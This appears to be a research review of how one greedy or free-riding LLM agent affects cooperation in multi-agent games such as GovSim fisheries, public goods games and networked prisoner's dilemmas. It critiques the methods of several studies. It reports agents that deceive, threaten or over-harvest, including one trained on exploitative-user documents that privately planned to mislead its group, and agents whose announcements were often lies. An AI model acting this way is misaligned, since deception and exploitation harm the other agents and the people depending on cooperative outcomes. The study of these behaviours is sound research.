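An agent could in principle avoid both problems by refusing to cooperate with the free-rider while still cooperating with everyone else. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to do roughly this in two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the payoff for full cooperation when they played each other or a partner that always cooperated, and they defected against a partner that always defected.

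In the chain that Lai and colleagues used, an agent like this could stop giving to the malicious agent and still treat its next partner normally, provided it knew that partner was new. The free-riding would then not affect the agent two steps away. In a shared pot, the same agent would have to choose between paying for the free-rider and withholding money from everyone.

### Free-riding can spread even if no agent changes

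If the other agents keep giving to a shared pot, the free-rider earns more than they do in every round. People who run many agents may well keep or copy the highest earners. Free-riders would then replace contributors, and free-riding would become more common without any agent learning it from another.

Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the earnings from their games. In each step, one agent compared its expected earnings with another's and was more likely to switch to the other's model if that model earned more. When the population was a single group of six, the simulation most often ended with Qwen3-235B, which gave the least relative to the others in its groups. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

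In a population of 30 agents that formed random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gives an equal share almost every time, did best at moderate and high risk. It took the lead once the population reached seven or eight agents. A low contributor always earns more than the rest of its own group, but in a larger population it also competes with agents in other groups, and those groups may have reached the target without it. At low risk, where reaching the target isn't worth the contributions, Qwen3-235B did best in both populations.

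## When one greedy agent exhausts a shared resource

A free-rider in a public goods game can withhold only its own contribution. Each round starts with new money, so if everyone else keeps giving, the loss stays the same from round to round. In a common-pool resource game, players harvest from a stock, such as the fish in a lake, that regrows only if enough is left. The fish that one player takes this month can't breed, so everyone finds fewer next month. One greedy agent can therefore ruin the whole group without changing anyone else's behaviour, so an empty lake is weak evidence that greed has spread.

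The harm can also reach agents that never interacted with the greedy one. If A, B and C from the earlier chain fished the same lake in turn and A overfished, C would find fewer fish even if B fished as usual.

### A lake that doubles every month

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, the simulation behind much of this research. Five LLM agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and the program removes all the catches at once. It then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A group survives if the stock lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and factories polluting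 a river. (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* includes a similar game for much larger groups.)

The group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. For a full lake that means 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons a month while the other four keep taking 10:

- In month 1, the group catches 60 tons. The remaining 40 double to 80.
- In month 2, it catches another 60. The remaining 20 double to 40.
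- In month 3, the agents want 60 tons but the lake holds only 40, so they empty it.

Even a small excess empties the lake, because each ton missing at the start of one month becomes two by the start of the next. If the greedy agent takes 11 tons instead of 20, the lake runs empty in month 6.

The other agents' reactions can speed up the collapse, delay it or prevent it. The table shows how many tons are in the lake at the start of each month when one agent always tries to take 20.

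| What each of the other four takes | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tons (copying) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 tons (no change) | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of the stock, rounded down | 100 | 80 | 56 | 32 | 0 |
| 7 tons (compensation) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the third row, the agents lower their catch as the lake shrinks, always taking an equal share of what the group could safely catch. This makes the lake last only one month longer. To save it, they have to take less than that share, and the greedy agent then earns almost three times as much as each of them. In the orchard game of *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, agents could also clean up to keep the apples growing, but here they can only catch less.

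Unlike free-riding in a public goods game, greed in this game doesn't always benefit the agent. If the others stay at 10 tons a month, the greedy agent catches 20 tons in each of the first two months and about 8 in the third, when the program allocates the last fish at random. Its total is about 48 tons, compared with the 120 it would catch by taking 10 a month for a full year. If the others catch less to compensate, it catches 240 tons over the year.

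### Many groups fail without a greedy agent

Eight of the 13 models in Piatti and colleagues' main comparison never kept any of the three resources going for 12 months, although nobody had told any agent to be greedy. Even the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in only 53% of runs. Many of these failures look like miscalculation. When the researchers told agents how much each could take without shrinking the stock, groups lasted four months longer on average. A collapse with a greedy agent present is therefore weak evidence that the agent caused it, unless similar groups survive without one.

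### A newcomer that doesn't care about the fish

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a greedy agent could disrupt an established group. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined with a prompt to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish were left. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, a difference of three runs out of 15.

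| Scenario | Runs that survived, ordinary group | Runs that survived, with newcomer | Average months, ordinary group | Average months, with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Pollution | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The newcomer never destroyed the fishery. In one published conversation, it had just caught 40 of the group's 80 tons for the month. Although the other four had averaged exactly their fair share of 10 tons each, the lake would start the next month at only 40 tons. When they objected, the newcomer offered to discuss a more balanced plan. In another run, it cut its catch after its first month. The group was able to change the greedy agent's behaviour here because the newcomer was a model with a selfish prompt, not a fixed script.

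The paper also appears to use the wrong baseline for the fishery. It compares average earnings of 81.0 in groups with the newcomer to 108.8 in ordinary groups, but 108.8 is the figure for GPT-4 Turbo. Ordinary GPT-4o groups earned 71.4, so earnings were higher with the newcomer, possibly because GPT-4o agents leave fish uncaught without the newcomer.

Of the five pasture runs, three must have lasted four months and two must have lasted five, because no other whole numbers fit the reported average and standard deviation. The newcomer arrived in month 4, so three groups lost the pasture in the newcomer's first month. All agents choose their harvests before seeing the others' choices, so the other four agents in those groups can't have been copying the newcomer.

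The pollution result is weaker than it looks. The river lasted an average of 3.4 months, so at least one group must have ruined it before the newcomer could do anything, and the published figures are consistent with two of the five groups having done so. In the remaining runs, the newcomer seems to have done most of the damage itself. The equality score, which is 100 when all agents earn the same, was 43, compared with 91 in ordinary groups, and it would have been higher if the others had copied the newcomer. If the other four took equal amounts, the newcomer took about three quarters of the total.

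Besides adding the newcomer, however, Piatti and colleagues told the four original agents that they cared about their village, and only four agents used the resource in the first three months. The test therefore lacks a matched control with the same four agents and an ordinary newcomer.

### One uncooperative agent among four

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in GovSim's three scenarios. One agent in a group of four was uncooperative in one of six ways: it took too much, rushed to take a large share first, deceived the others, threatened them, punished them for taking too much, or grabbed resources out of fear of a shortage. Another model planned this agent's behaviour month by month and revised the plan as the game went on.

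The table gives average survival times and overuse, the share of harvesting decisions above the sustainable limit. The figures with an uncooperative agent are averages over all six behaviours. The last column gives the maximum expected overuse, calculated by assuming that the uncooperative agent exceeded the limit every month and the other three did so as often as agents in ordinary groups.

| Model | Months, all cooperative | Months, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative | Most that one agent would explain |
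|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% | 51% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% | 57% |

Only the two GPT models achieved the "perfect system stability" that Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute to cooperative groups. Llama 3.3 70B groups survived the full 12 months in only 20% of runs when every agent was cooperative. Mistral 7B groups always failed in the first month, so an uncooperative agent could not shorten their survival. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the GPT models, whose groups lasted about half as long with one uncooperative agent.

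With GPT-5-mini, a single over-harvester could account for all of the overuse. With GPT-4.1-mini and three other models, at least one of the remaining agents must also have exceeded the limit more often than usual. Greed may have spread to those agents, but they could also have exceeded the limit without changing their catches, because the limit falls with the stock.

In one published plan, a greedy agent takes 25 tons a month. If the other three keep taking 10 tons each, the average catch in cooperative GPT groups, the lake starts the first four months at 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons and runs empty in the fourth. An equal share of the sustainable catch is 12.5 tons in the first month but only 8.75 in the third and 3.75 in the fourth. If overuse means taking more than that share, the other three agents start overusing the lake in month 3 without changing their catch. Over the four months, 10 of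 the group's 16 decisions count as overuse, or 63%, although only the greedy agent took more than the cooperative average.

In the same example, the others would only have to cut their catches from 10 tons each to 8 at the start to save the lake. The group would then take 49 tons a month, and the lake would stay full. So if a GPT group collapsed when facing such an agent, that would show that the others didn't compensate enough, but not that they became greedy.

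### Which behaviour emptied the lake fastest

Kulshreshtha and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the six behaviours in the fishery. The lake emptied fastest when an agent took too much or rushed to take a large share first. It emptied more slowly with threats and panic buying, and more slowly still with deception. Groups with a punishing agent lasted longest.

This order suggests that direct depletion does more damage than provoking the others. Groups exposed to threats or panic lasted longer than groups with an agent that simply took a lot, even though threats and panic might lead the others to grab fish too. However, the behaviours also differ in how much the uncooperative agent takes and when it starts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of provocation. Reported survival was near zero with the two fastest behaviours, but the 25-ton plan would take four months to empty the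 lake if the others held steady, so either the uncooperative agent took more than planned or the others also increased their catch.

The punishing agent was supposed to over-harvest only after another agent had taken too much, which cooperative GPT-4.1-mini agents never did. Yet no group with this model survived the full 12 months under any of the six behaviours. The published example may explain why. Its punisher set a limit of 8 tons, which agents taking a sustainable 10 tons would break, and then planned to take 40 tons a month for the rest of the game. A group could therefore set off the punishment, and collapse, without any agent becoming greedier.

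The threatening agent did similar damage in all three scenarios. The GPT-4.1-mini groups' combined score for survival, earnings, equality and overuse fell from 100 to 20 in the fishery and by about 85% in the other two.

### What would separate depletion from copying

Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't report separate harvests for the three ordinary agents, so their results can't show how much of a collapse the uncooperative agent caused. These figures would be easy to collect, since the simulation records every catch. Researchers could then replay the uncooperative agent's harvests alongside three scripted agents that always take the ordinary agents' usual amount. If the resource collapsed sooner in the real run than in the scripted one, the ordinary agents had sped up the collapse, and if it lasted longer, they had partly compensated for the uncooperative agent.

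Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used a better comparison group in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI. The users in these documents mostly wanted to help others in one version and to exploit them in another. They then put one trained agent in a group with four reference agents sharing a GovSim-style resource. None of the 15 groups with an agent trained on exploitative users lasted 12 months, compared with 14 of the 15 groups with an agent trained on helpful users.

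The groups differed only in one agent's training, so that agent must have caused the difference. It had no instruction to be greedy, which makes the result more worrying than the newcomer test. But the collapses alone don't show whether the four reference agents also took more than usual. In the first month of every run, the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others, so it may have tried to influence their decisions as well as depleting the stock.

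### Agents may react to the stock instead of to one another

A shrinking stock can also change agents' behaviour even if they don't copy each other. They may take as much as they can before it runs out, or hold back to let it recover. They only need to see the level of the stock, so a greedy agent could affect them even if they never learned what it had taken.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with no bad agent and no chance for agents to copy one another. Four copies of a model each ran a small electricity producer that made power by day and needed it at night. They shared an energy reserve but could not communicate or see what the others put in or took out. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running.

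After using their own power, the four agents needed a total of 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. The researchers varied how fast the reserve could refill. When it could regain at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round at the level where it refilled fastest, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy. When it could regain at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round, the agents practically emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The researchers calculated that the agents could have preserved it, for example by switching off some of their flexible demand.

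Imitation can't explain these failures, because no agent could see another's behaviour. The agents could still react to the falling reserve, but in the first half of the game they were already asking for more than it could replace. If the researchers had planted a greedy agent under these conditions, it would probably have been blamed for a collapse that would have happened without it.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how agents react to the level of a shared stock. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours on a network and drew down a common "biosphere", which their instructions falsely said they could restore. In one test, some groups were told how much of the biosphere was left. When it started large, these groups ended with 57% of it, compared with 73% for groups that weren't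 told. The researchers attribute this to agents becoming less careful once they knew the stock was safe. The paper's abstract, however, describes the opposite effect.

When the biosphere started small, showing agents how much of it remained reduced the average number of attacks per run from 284 to 223, which doesn't look like panic. Every group exhausted the biosphere with or without this information, and each condition had only five runs, so the results are limited evidence about how scarcity affects harvesting.

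The same experiment suggests that dishonesty is not a reliable sign of greed. Agents announced whom they would attack next, and 44% of these announcements were false even when the prompt didn't mention lying. When the prompt explicitly allowed lying, the figure rose to 65%, yet the groups preserved slightly more of the biosphere. Most of the lies were empty threats or named the wrong target, and agents rarely promised peace and then attacked.

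## How the shape of the network changes the spread

The links between agents determine how many of them a defector can reach directly and how many it can reach only through others. Most LLM experiments on this subject compare average cooperation across whole networks, and none reports what agents did at each distance from a single defector. They suggest that the network's shape can affect cooperation, but that the model and the wording of the prompt often affect it more.

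### Counting neighbours

Four network shapes are common. On a ring, each agent has links to the nearest few agents on either side. Grids are similar, and researchers call both lattices. A small-world network is a ring with some links moved to randomly chosen agents, which creates shortcuts. A scale-free network grows one agent at a time, and each new agent is more likely to link to agents that already have many links. It ends up with a few highly connected hubs, while most agents have only a few links. In a fully mixed group, each agent interacts with all the others, or with random partners who change every round.

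In a ring of 50 agents, suppose each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side. A defector then has four direct neighbours, and the next two agents on each side are two steps away. If one of the defector's links moves to an agent across the ring, the defector still has four direct neighbours. But the number of agents two steps away rises from four to eight, because the distant agent has four other neighbours of its own.

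The effect of a hub is easiest to see in a star network, where every other agent is linked only to the hub.

| Network of 50 agents | Agents one step from the defector | Agents two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 2 | 2 |
| Ring, four neighbours each | 4 | 4 |
| The same ring with one of the defector's links moved | 4 | 8 |
| Star, defector at the hub | 49 | 0 |
| Star, defector on the edge | 1 | 48 |
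| Fully mixed | 49 | 0 |

Having more neighbours doesn't necessarily let a defector do more damage, because those neighbours may have more partners too. Suppose agents usually give $80 and follow the response-slope model with b = 0.5. On a ring with four neighbours each, the defector lowers the average contribution each neighbour sees by $20, so each of the four cuts its giving by $10. In the fully mixed group, each of the 49 others cuts its giving by only 82 cents. The total first-round cut is $40 in both networks. Once contributions settle, the others together withhold about $59 on a ring with two neighbours each and $78 in the fully mixed group.

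A defecting hub reduces the other agents' total giving much more than a defecting agent on the edge does. If the hub of the star defects, each of the 49 other agents cuts its giving by $40 because the hub is its only partner, for a total of $1,960. If an agent on the edge defects, the hub responds very little because that agent is only one of its 49 partners, and the total cut is about $27.

### What imitation models predict

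Long before LLMs, researchers simulated simple agents that copy neighbours who earn more. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) placed 1,000 such agents on a ring, a small-world network and a scale-free network, with four neighbours each on average. Every agent hosts a public goods game with its neighbours and joins the games they host, so on the ring each agent plays five games with five players each. A cooperator contributes 1 unit to every game it plays, a defector contributes nothing, and the pot is then multiplied by a factor r.

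A lone defector on this ring has four cooperating partners in each game. It receives 4r/5 from each of its five games, or 4r in total. The highest-earning cooperator it can copy is two places away. That cooperator plays three games with the defector and two without, so it receives 3 × 4r/5 + 2r = 22r/5, but it also contributes 5. The defector earns more whenever r is below 12.5, and Manfredi and colleagues tested values only up to 5. Agents copy only those who earn more, so the lone defector never switches to cooperating.

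Defection still doesn't take over the ring, because neighbouring defectors reduce each other's earnings. The table shows earnings at r = 4 for a block of defectors surrounded by cooperators.

| Defectors side by side | Defector at the end of the block earns | Best-off cooperator it can copy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 10.2 |

Once the block reaches four defectors, those at its ends can do better by copying a cooperator, so the block tends to shrink again. The simulations at r = 4 started with half the agents defecting. About 98% of agents ended up cooperating, but small groups of defectors always survived.

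Manfredi and colleagues then made agents partly conformist, so they were more likely to copy a neighbour whose behaviour matched the local majority. On the ring, even weak conformity eliminated the surviving defectors at r = 4. Conformity couldn't change the behaviour of a malicious agent, which is fixed, but it would make that agent's neighbours less likely to copy it.

Shortcuts greatly reduced cooperation at r = 3. About 70% of agents cooperated at the end on the ring, but only 1% on a small-world network with one link in 20 moved. Manfredi and colleagues think that defectors invade less compact groups of cooperators more easily. At r = 4, the difference was small (98% on the ring and 92% on the small-world network). In the scale-free network at r = 4, without conformity, all agents ended up cooperating, but when they gave payoffs and conformity equal weight on average, only 71% did. Hubs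 that would otherwise have kept cooperating because it earned them high payoffs now followed their many neighbours.

Only some of the LLM experiments below show agents their neighbours' earnings, which they would need in order to copy in this way.

### Fixed neighbours help people more reliably than LLM agents

In 2014, Rand and colleagues found that people on a ring keep cooperating if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating exceeds the number of neighbours. With two neighbours, for example, an act that costs 10 points per neighbour must give each neighbour more than 20. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used groups of 8 or 25 agents with two, four or six neighbours each, and ran each setup five times.

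In the larger groups, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the network or the payoffs. In the smaller groups, GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than on a fixed ring, the reverse of what people do. In the larger groups, GPT-4 responded to the network, cooperating often when each agent had two neighbours and the benefits were high, and less on denser rings. Han and colleagues conclude that neither model seems to recognize the network it is in, but their GPT-4 results don't fully support this. The prompt also told the models to pretend to be human, so their choices may reflect predictions of how people would play.

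Another of their tests comes closer to measuring spread. One LLM agent played 25 rounds with four scripted neighbours. All four cooperated for the first five rounds, then one, two or three of them defected for the rest. The agent's cooperation began to fall even with one defector, and with three, Claude and GPT-4 almost stopped cooperating. However, the paper is inconsistent about which models responded. In its discussion, the models that responded are GPT-4 and Mistral, while the others drifted towards random choices even among cooperators. Han and colleagues report no runs in which all four neighbours kept cooperating, so the test can't separate this drift from the defectors' influence. It also can't detect a second-order effect, because scripted neighbours don't react.

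*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* made a larger comparison with a newer model, Llama 4. Its agents took the places of people in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment. One network was a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In the control games, the links changed every round, but each agent kept the same number of neighbours. The table shows how often players cooperated.

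| Network | People, fixed links | People, changing links | Llama 4, fixed links | Llama 4, changing links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Among people, cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher with fixed links on both networks. With Llama 4, it was 5 points higher on the lattice but 5 points lower on the unequal network. So an LLM population can benefit from fixed neighbours, but not reliably. With fixed links, cooperation differed by only about 2 points between the two networks. The choice of model mattered more, since cooperation varied widely among the nine models tested on the same lattice.

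On the fixed lattice, Llama 4 agents that had just defected were, oddly, less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. An additional defecting neighbour would make such an agent more likely to cooperate, which can work against the spread of defection.

### Do shortcuts carry defection to distant groups?

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) argues that the shape of the network affects how free-riding spreads. Fifty agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours for 20 rounds. They could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and its prompt included the share of its neighbours that had cooperated in the previous round.

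Qiu compared a "regular" network, in which every agent had four neighbours, with two small-world networks and a scale-free one. The cooperation figures below show the share of links on which both agents cooperated, for three random seeds. The seeds changed the links and the placement of personalities. Clustering measures how often an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. The clustering and distance figures describe one set of networks.

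| Network | Clustering | Average steps between agents | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.09 | 3.0 | 48% | 65% | 52% |
| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 0.34 | 3.6 | 46% | 63% | 51% |
| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 0.14 | 3.0 | 37% | 58% | 48% |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 2.5 | 42% | 55% | 46% |

Cooperation fell as more links were moved in all three cases, and also in networks of 100 and 300 agents. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly reliable for this model, although cooperation in the regular network varied by 17 points between seeds, more than it differed between any two networks with the same seed. With two other small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, cooperation was much lower, and moving half the links reduced it by only about 1 point.

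Qiu's explanation is less convincing. In this account, tight local groups protect cooperators in the regular network, and shortcuts let exploitative agents get around that protection. But the regular network had the least clustering of the four. A real ring of this size would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average distance of 6.6 steps. The reported 0.09 and 3.0 are typical of a network in which everyone has four random neighbours, so the regular network probably had many shortcuts already.

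Unequal numbers of neighbours fit the results better than shortcuts do. In the regular network, every agent has four neighbours. The number varies slightly between agents when 10% of the links are moved, more when 50% are moved, and most in a scale-free network. Cooperation fell in this order for two of the three seeds and in both larger sizes. This is only a pattern across a few networks, but shortcuts can't explain why a network that already had so many of them did best.

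### What the personality prompts do

Nearly all the cooperation in *NetworkGames* came from the personality descriptions. In two-player games, agents with "feeling" types, described in terms such as valuing harmony or caring about others, cooperated 76% of the time, while "thinking" types, described in terms such as rational or efficient, cooperated 22% of the time. When Qiu removed all mention of personality, cooperation fell to 7%. The cooperative groups that shortcuts supposedly destabilized therefore consisted largely of agents told to be considerate, and the model tended to defect by default.

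Agents could also see their partner's personality type in the prompt. Even agents with no personality of their own tended to cooperate with feeling types and defect against thinking types, so an agent could defect because of its partner's label, without having been exposed to bad behaviour. Deleting the record of past games with a partner left average cooperation at 49%, which suggests reciprocity played little part.

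Removing the line about the neighbours eliminated the differences between networks. Both agents then cooperated on 23% to 25% of links in every network, about what chance would produce if each agent cooperated half the time. The line stated which choice most neighbours had made, so it may have encouraged agents to follow the majority. *NetworkGames* is therefore reasonable evidence that a network can change how agents with assigned characters respond to a summary of their neighbours' choices. It provides little evidence about how free-riding would spread among ordinary copies of a model.

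A small change to a prompt can have a larger effect than the network in other tasks too. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b searched a grid for high payoffs. Although they copied their neighbours much more often than people do, one sentence about how to begin changed the group's payoff more than three times as much as the choice of network did. Searching isn't a social dilemma, so the ratio may be different for public goods games.

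### A defector at the hub

Qiu also gave the best-connected 10% of agents (the hubs) in a scale-free network the same personality. Both agents cooperated on 68% of links when the hubs were sociable and caring, compared with 44% when personalities were random and 28% when the hubs were "commanders", who value success and efficiency. The order was the same with two other seeds.

This shows that hubs matter, but not that their behaviour spread. In a scale-free network of 50 agents, the five most connected agents are usually on roughly 45 of the 96 links. If those five always defected, none of their links could have mutual cooperation. Even if the other agents didn't change their behaviour, the share of cooperative links would fall from 44% to about 23%, below the 28% Qiu observed. To detect spread, Qiu would have needed to report cooperation separately for links that didn't involve a hub.

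In the largest network, with 300 agents, commander hubs lowered cooperation by 7 points, compared with 16 points in the first network of 50 agents. Qiu noticed that some groups of cooperators survived at the edge, far from the hubs. This is consistent with influence fading with distance, but the observation comes from a picture of the final round, not a measurement.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) placed one hostile agent in a group of four that exchanged messages in a coordination game. When every message reached everyone, the other three agents cooperated 50% of the time. In a star network, they cooperated only 13% to 28% of the time, depending on where the hostile agent was placed. Agents in a star cooperated only 24% of the time even without a hostile agent, so most of the drop in cooperation seems to come from the star itself, although the paper concludes that the star makes the attack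 more damaging.

Missing information doesn't explain this either, because agents in a "silent" version of the ring always cooperated even though they saw messages from only two of the other three players. How the prompt presented the restriction may have mattered more than the restriction itself.

### Unfair rules in a small-world network

In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different source of bad behaviour, unfair burdens. Their simulation, ProSim, put 104 GPT-4o agents on a small-world network with six neighbours each and 20% of the links rewired. A fifth of the agents faced unfair burdens, such as having to donate as much as someone much richer. In each of 30 rounds, the simulation activated a random 10% of the links, and agents could see their active neighbours' latest answers. All agents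 then rated how willing they were to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle.

Willingness fell over time, even among agents that had not faced unfair burdens themselves. By round 10, most agents reported more unfairness than before. Zhou and colleagues describe this as social contagion through the network.

However, much of this spread could have happened in one step, from unfairly treated agents to their direct neighbours. When a fifth of the agents are treated unfairly and everyone has six neighbours, about 74% of the remaining agents have at least one unfairly treated neighbour. By round 10, about 57% of the remaining agents would have had an active link to such a neighbour. Adding the unfairly treated agents themselves brings the total to about two thirds of the population, so a majority could report unfairness without any influence reaching beyond direct neighbours.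 Zhou and colleagues don't separate agents by their distance from the unfairly treated ones or report results for a matched network with fair rules. The answers were also statements of intention, which cost the agents nothing, whereas contributing to a pot has a cost.

### Do agents follow the peers they can see?

Ilami and Heydari ran the best test of whether behaviour spreads along links. Their ten agents shared one pot and differed only in whose past contributions they could see. Each agent ran Qwen 2.5 7B and had 20 tokens per round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 5.

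Ilami and Heydari fitted this equation to about 26,000 decisions:

change in contribution = constant + b<sub>obs</sub> × (average of observed peers) + b<sub>non</sub> × (average of unobserved peers) + b<sub>own</sub> × (own contribution)

The change runs from the previous round to the current one, and everything on the right comes from the previous round. Each term has a purpose:

- The coefficient b<sub>obs</sub> measures how strongly an agent follows the peers it can see.
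- The coefficient b<sub>non</sub> does the same for peers it can't see. If the whole group were simply drifting downwards together, both averages would predict an agent's next move.
- The agent's own contribution accounts for the tendency of unusually high or low contributions to return to normal.

In the public goods game, b<sub>obs</sub> was 0.38, which was 0.39 higher than b<sub>non</sub>, so b<sub>non</sub> was about −0.01. The equation predicts that an agent would give 1.9 tokens less in the next round if its observed peers had averaged 7 tokens instead of 12. The same drop among unobserved peers would make almost no difference. Because the agents were identical copies and the experimenters chose the links, these results are strong evidence that seeing a peer's contribution influences how much an agent gives.

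The slope of 0.38 is close to the 0.425 that Fischbacher and Gächter measured in students. But the agents responded to a low contributor only when they could observe it, even though an unobserved one cost them just as much money. Watching alone had little effect on the human gamers and the participants in the theft experiment, but for this model, seeing what a particular peer gave seems to matter much more than the loss it causes.

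The coefficients also allow a rough forecast of a single free-rider's effect. Suppose each agent sees four others and everyone usually gives 12 tokens, but one agent gives nothing. For an agent that sees the free-rider, the average of its peers drops by 3 tokens, so it gives about 1.1 tokens less. An agent that sees one of these direct neighbours and three unaffected agents gives about 0.1 tokens less. This second-order effect would be very small, although repeated rounds could enlarge it.

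The regression doesn't test this forecast. It groups agents two links away with those farther off as unobserved peers, and it uses only the previous round, whereas influence takes two rounds to pass through an intermediary. Ilami and Heydari logged every action and link, so they could add to the regression what agents two links away contributed two rounds earlier. But they planted no defector, so this would measure how ordinary variation in giving spreads, not the effect of a persistent free-rider.

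### Separate groups did worst

Ilami and Heydari also compared four networks, each with 40 observation links. The barbell network joined two tight groups by only a narrow bridge, and the expander network mixed all the agents well. The regular network gave each agent the same number of links, while the hub network concentrated links on a few agents. The contributions below are converted from the reported group earnings, which give early rounds slightly more weight.

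| Who could see whom | Average contribution out of 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw individual contributions | 13.1 |
| Hub network | 12.3 |
| Regular network | 12.1 |
| Expander | 10.7 |
| Barbell | 7.1 |
| Everyone saw everyone (90 links) | 5.7 |

The barbell network had by far the most clustering of the four, so tight groups did not protect cooperation here. Ilami and Heydari suggest that low giving became entrenched within each group, with too little outside influence to correct it. They acknowledge that four networks are too few to determine which property was responsible.

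Copying alone can't explain the decline. If agents moved towards the average of what they saw, and everyone was equally visible, high contributors would pull others up as much as low contributors pulled them down. The agents must have reacted more strongly to low contributions, or seeing individual amounts must have lowered their giving in some other way. If they did react more strongly to low contributions, the forecast above would understate the effect of a free-rider.

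### Few studies plant a single defector

| Study | Single planted defector | What it compares | Results by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Yes, in one test | Fixed rings and random partners | One step only |
| *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* | No | A lattice, an unequal network and changing links | None |
| Qiu | No | Four networks and different hubs | None |
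| *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | Yes | Open messages, a ring and a star | Average of all the other agents |
| Zhou and colleagues | No, a fifth of agents face unfair rules | Rounds on one small-world network | None |
| Ilami and Heydari | No | Amount and arrangement of observation links | Observed and unobserved peers |

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* came closest to a design that could measure effects on second-order neighbours. When the hostile agent is one of the outer agents in a four-agent star, the hub is one step away and the other two agents are two steps away. Separate cooperation rates for the hub and those two agents would have given a measure of the second-order effect, though in a coordination game.

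Comparing whole networks would probably miss the effect of a single defector. Suppose one defector on a ring of 50 agents lowered cooperation by 20 points among its four direct neighbours and by 5 points among the four agents two steps away. The average for the other 49 agents would fall by only 2 points, while cooperation in Qiu's regular network varied by 17 points between random seeds.

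## How reasoning, memory, punishment and steadfast cooperators change the spread

The same defector can affect two groups with the same network very differently, because agents differ in how they respond to it. Researchers have tested four things that might change the response: reasoning at length before each move, seeing more past rounds, being able to punish, and playing alongside agents that keep cooperating. In the response-slope model, any of these could change the slope b, the usual amount u, or both. A low u is easy to mistake for the spread of free-riding, because a group with a low u gives little even if its members never react to one another.

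### Reasoning models that free-ride without a bad example

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, the agents first chose between two groups, only one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. The researchers compared conventional models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

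| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of free-riders | Chose the group with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
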